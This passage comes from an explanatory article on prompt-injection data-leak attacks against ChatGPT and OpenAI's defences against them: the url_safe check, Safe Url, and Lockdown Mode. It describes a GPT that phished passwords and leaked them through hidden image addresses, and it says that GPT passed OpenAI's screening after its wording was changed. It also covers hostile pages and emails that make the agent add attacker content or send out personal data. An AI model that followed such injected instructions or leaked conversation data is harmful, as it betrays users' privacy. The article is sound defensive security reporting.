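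Users now have some choice about when ChatGPT asks permission to use an app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every use to allowing everything, though not every account or app offers them all. OpenAI may still require approval for sharing sensitive information, or refuse the request. One intermediate setting lets ChatGPT read from an app freely but makes it ask before changing anything. Under that setting, a hostile page could in principle get ChatGPT to open the user's latest email without asking, as in the Zapier attack. The email's privacy would then depend on controlling where ChatGPT could send it.

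## December 2023 to 2026: OpenAI's checks on web addresses

OpenAI still had no such control over images in late 2023. When it let users build and share GPTs that November, Rehberger built one to show that the image leak still worked.

### A game that collected passwords

Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes a GPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, it first asked the player for an email address, supposedly to personalise the experience, and for a password as part of a "security process". It then sent the answers to Rehberger's server through a hidden image.

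The builder of a GPT writes its instructions, so Rehberger could instruct his to steal data without using indirect prompt injection. Many people would refuse to type a password into a game of tic-tac-toe, but the GPT could also forward anything else they wrote in the chat.

OpenAI screened GPTs before publication and rejected Rehberger's first version. He changed some of the wording, and the GPT passed. He made it available only to people who had the link, to keep it out of OpenAI's store. He reported it to OpenAI on 13 November. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" two days later and didn't answer his two follow-up messages, so he published the demonstration on 12 December.

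About a week later he tried the GPT on a volunteer, and the conversation arrived on his server as before. The next day he noticed that ChatGPT's website had started checking image addresses.

### url_safe

As Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains, the chat window now sent each image's address to a service on OpenAI's server, called `url_safe`, before loading the image. For an image that the server refused, the exchange looked roughly like this:

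```
request:  url_safe?url=https://example.com/dog.jpg?note=good-morning
reply:    {"safe": false}
```

The browser never contacted example.com after that reply, so the note didn't appear in the site's log. The check sent the full address to OpenAI, which already had the conversation.

Microsoft's Content Security Policy for Bing Chat was a list of allowed hosts that anyone could read in their browser. OpenAI's server checked each address separately, so ChatGPT could still show images from across the web. OpenAI could also search its logs of these requests for signs of an attack. But it kept the rule secret, so outsiders could learn about it only by trying addresses and seeing which ones loaded.

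Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own website, and nine loaded. He couldn't see why the server approved one image and refused another whose file name differed by a single letter. He wondered whether OpenAI was looking addresses up in the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and hoped that a language model wasn't making the decision alone. The approved addresses still let him leak a two-letter word from a chat. Leaking anything longer would have been slow, and the user or OpenAI might have noticed the extra requests. He suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in each answer.

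The iPhone app was a bigger problem because it didn't have the check yet, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger thought the same was probably true on Android. The check ran in the web version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to add it to every other version separately. Rehberger guessed OpenAI had chosen this design so that answers could keep appearing bit by bit, but said a check on the server might have protected every version at once.

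Willison (2023) welcomed the change but called it "a half-baked solution" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a note with the same title as Rehberger's post. He found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from other sites, and he expected that a creative attacker could hide data in a part of the address that the check overlooked. His doubts seem justified, since the check gave nine approvals out of 36, though it did make it much harder to send out a whole conversation at once.

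Researchers reported further gaps in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

### The public index check

OpenAI first explained its rule on 28 January 2026, in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* and an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. By then ChatGPT could also work as an agent, opening pages and following links on a user's behalf. Requests for those pages could carry private text to a server, just as image requests could.

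OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough protection. The first is that many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. If the check looks only at the first site, an attacker can sometimes use a link to a trusted site that forwards the request to the attacker's own server. The second is that a strict list would leave out most of the web, and users who see warnings all day learn to click through them. The leaks from Bard and Superhuman AI add a third reason, since in both cases strangers could collect data through the trusted host itself.

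OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address is already public. If an address was on the open web independently of anyone's conversation, it is much less likely to contain a user's private data. OpenAI finds such addresses with a crawler, a program that scans public pages and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. If it did, it could record an address containing a user's secret, and that address would then count as public.

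For example, a public page about dogs might include a picture at `example.com/dog.jpg`, and the crawler might have recorded this address. If a user asks ChatGPT about a dog breed and the model puts the picture in its answer, ChatGPT loads it without asking the user, because the address is in the index. The owner of example.com can see that somebody requested the picture, but the address contains nothing from the chat.

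Now suppose that the user has mentioned a planned move, and that a hostile page makes the model add this to the address:

`example.com/dog.jpg?note=moving-to-leeds-in-may`

A list of trusted sites would treat both addresses alike because they are on the same site. The index has no match for the second one because the model has only just composed it, so ChatGPT won't load it automatically. The system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning, titled "Check this link is safe", that the link isn't verified and may share conversation data with another site. The warning also displays the address, so this user could spot the note about Leeds, though encoded text would be harder to recognise. The user can still choose to open the link.

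The rule will also catch harmless addresses that aren't in the index, such as a page that went online a minute ago or a link that a shop created for one customer. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats an address that the user types into the chat as safe for that session.

OpenAI says the rule is meant only to stop an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to trick the user, or that browsing is safe in other respects. A user who clicks past the warning can still send out private text.

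In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the rule "a significant improvement" and praised OpenAI for publishing it. His 2023 guess that the check used a search index was partly right, but the index turned out to be OpenAI's own.

Rehberger didn't consider the problem solved. The owner of a server can still see that someone has requested a public address, so small leaks remain possible, as OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper. An attacker would struggle to extract a long conversation this way, but sometimes needs only a few characters. To make such leaks harder, Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT save each response for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session.

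He also worried that OpenAI might not use the check everywhere, since some of its developers might not know about it. He had often seen this happen with good safeguards in his career. It had already happened with `url_safe`, which was at first missing from both the iPhone and Mac apps.

### Safe Url in Atlas and Deep Research

OpenAI was using the check in more products by March 2026. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls it Safe Url and says it covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. It also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that consults many sources to answer a question. A bookmark can leak data because opening it later sends any data in its address to a server.

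When Safe Url detects that information from a conversation would go to an outside party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Showing the information helps because a user can judge "this will send your address to example.com" much more easily than a long string of codes.

OpenAI regards Safe Url as a backup. In most of the attacks it knows about, the model refuses because of its safety training. But the post includes an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025. An email that looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring contained instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

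Filters for malicious text usually miss messages like this. OpenAI compares recognising them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It prefers to limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service worker can issue. Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat followed similar reasoning.

### Lockdown Mode

Safe Url checks individual requests, while Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, turns off or restricts whole features that could send data out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company introduced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

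OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, sets out the restrictions in force in early December 2026:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let its code connect to the network |
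| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis |

Users can still upload pictures and have ChatGPT generate new ones.

Stored copies prevent the small leaks that the public index check allows. ChatGPT reads the copy inside OpenAI's own network, so the website receives no request, even for a public address. The restriction on images resembles what Samoilenko wanted in 2023, but it applies only to people who choose the setting.

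Lockdown Mode doesn't keep hostile instructions out of the chat. Instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also says it can't guarantee that no data will leak, partly because some apps may remain connected. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which apps people can use with the mode on. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

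Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the mode "looks really good to me". He liked that it relied on fixed restrictions, because an attacker who can fool one AI system may also fool another that checks its work. But he pointed out that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

OpenAI had said in February that most users didn't need Lockdown Mode. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. That is a reasonable way to decide who should give up Deep Research and live browsing, but it doesn't refute Willison's point. OpenAI concedes much of that point in *Elevated Risk labels*, where it says that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

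### Images on summarised pages, May 2026

Three years after Rehberger's demonstration with WebPilot, the security firm Permiso found that a web page could still make ChatGPT load an attacker's image. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, describes tests in which a researcher used Firefox to open a page with hidden instructions and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page, then added a fake security alert with a link or image that the attacker had chosen.

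In one test the picture was a QR code. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on their phone, where their computer's protections wouldn't apply. Permiso got the same result when it ran the tests on a page on GitHub and on a page it hosted itself.

The picture loaded automatically, so the attacker's server received the user's IP address, a description of their browser, the time of the request and, in some cases, the site it came from. Permiso points out that these details could confirm that a particular person had read a certain page through ChatGPT, which would help an attacker prepare a more targeted attack. An attacker who owned the page would already have received most of these details when the user opened it, so the attacker gains more when they have only added text to someone else's page.

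Permiso did not show any chat text leaking through these requests. The attacker had written the image addresses in advance, so they contained nothing from the conversation. The public index check is meant to stop addresses that ChatGPT composes from a chat, as in Rehberger's attack. It allows a fixed address if the crawler has already recorded it. Permiso doesn't say whether the crawler had recorded these addresses, so its tests can't show whether the check allowed the images or wasn't in use.

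Permiso had first reported the problem on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May, and its timeline mentions no fix before publication. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI planned to change it.

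### ChatGPT in late 2026

A small test in August 2026 gave a more encouraging result. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave ChatGPT a made-up secret and then asked it to summarise public web pages that contained instructions to reveal it. ChatGPT didn't reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, but with so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 7.4 percent.

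Rahman and Kim couldn't tell whether the model, OpenAI's hidden instructions to it, a filter on the pages it read, or something else had protected the secret. They also counted a leak only when the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and they didn't connect any apps. The result is therefore evidence that ChatGPT resisted these pages, but it isn't a test of the public index check.

Flaws in other parts of ChatGPT could still let data out. In October, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) described a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take over a user's session and send private data out through an image reference. On 5 November, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security firm Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had fixed this bypass on 18 September.
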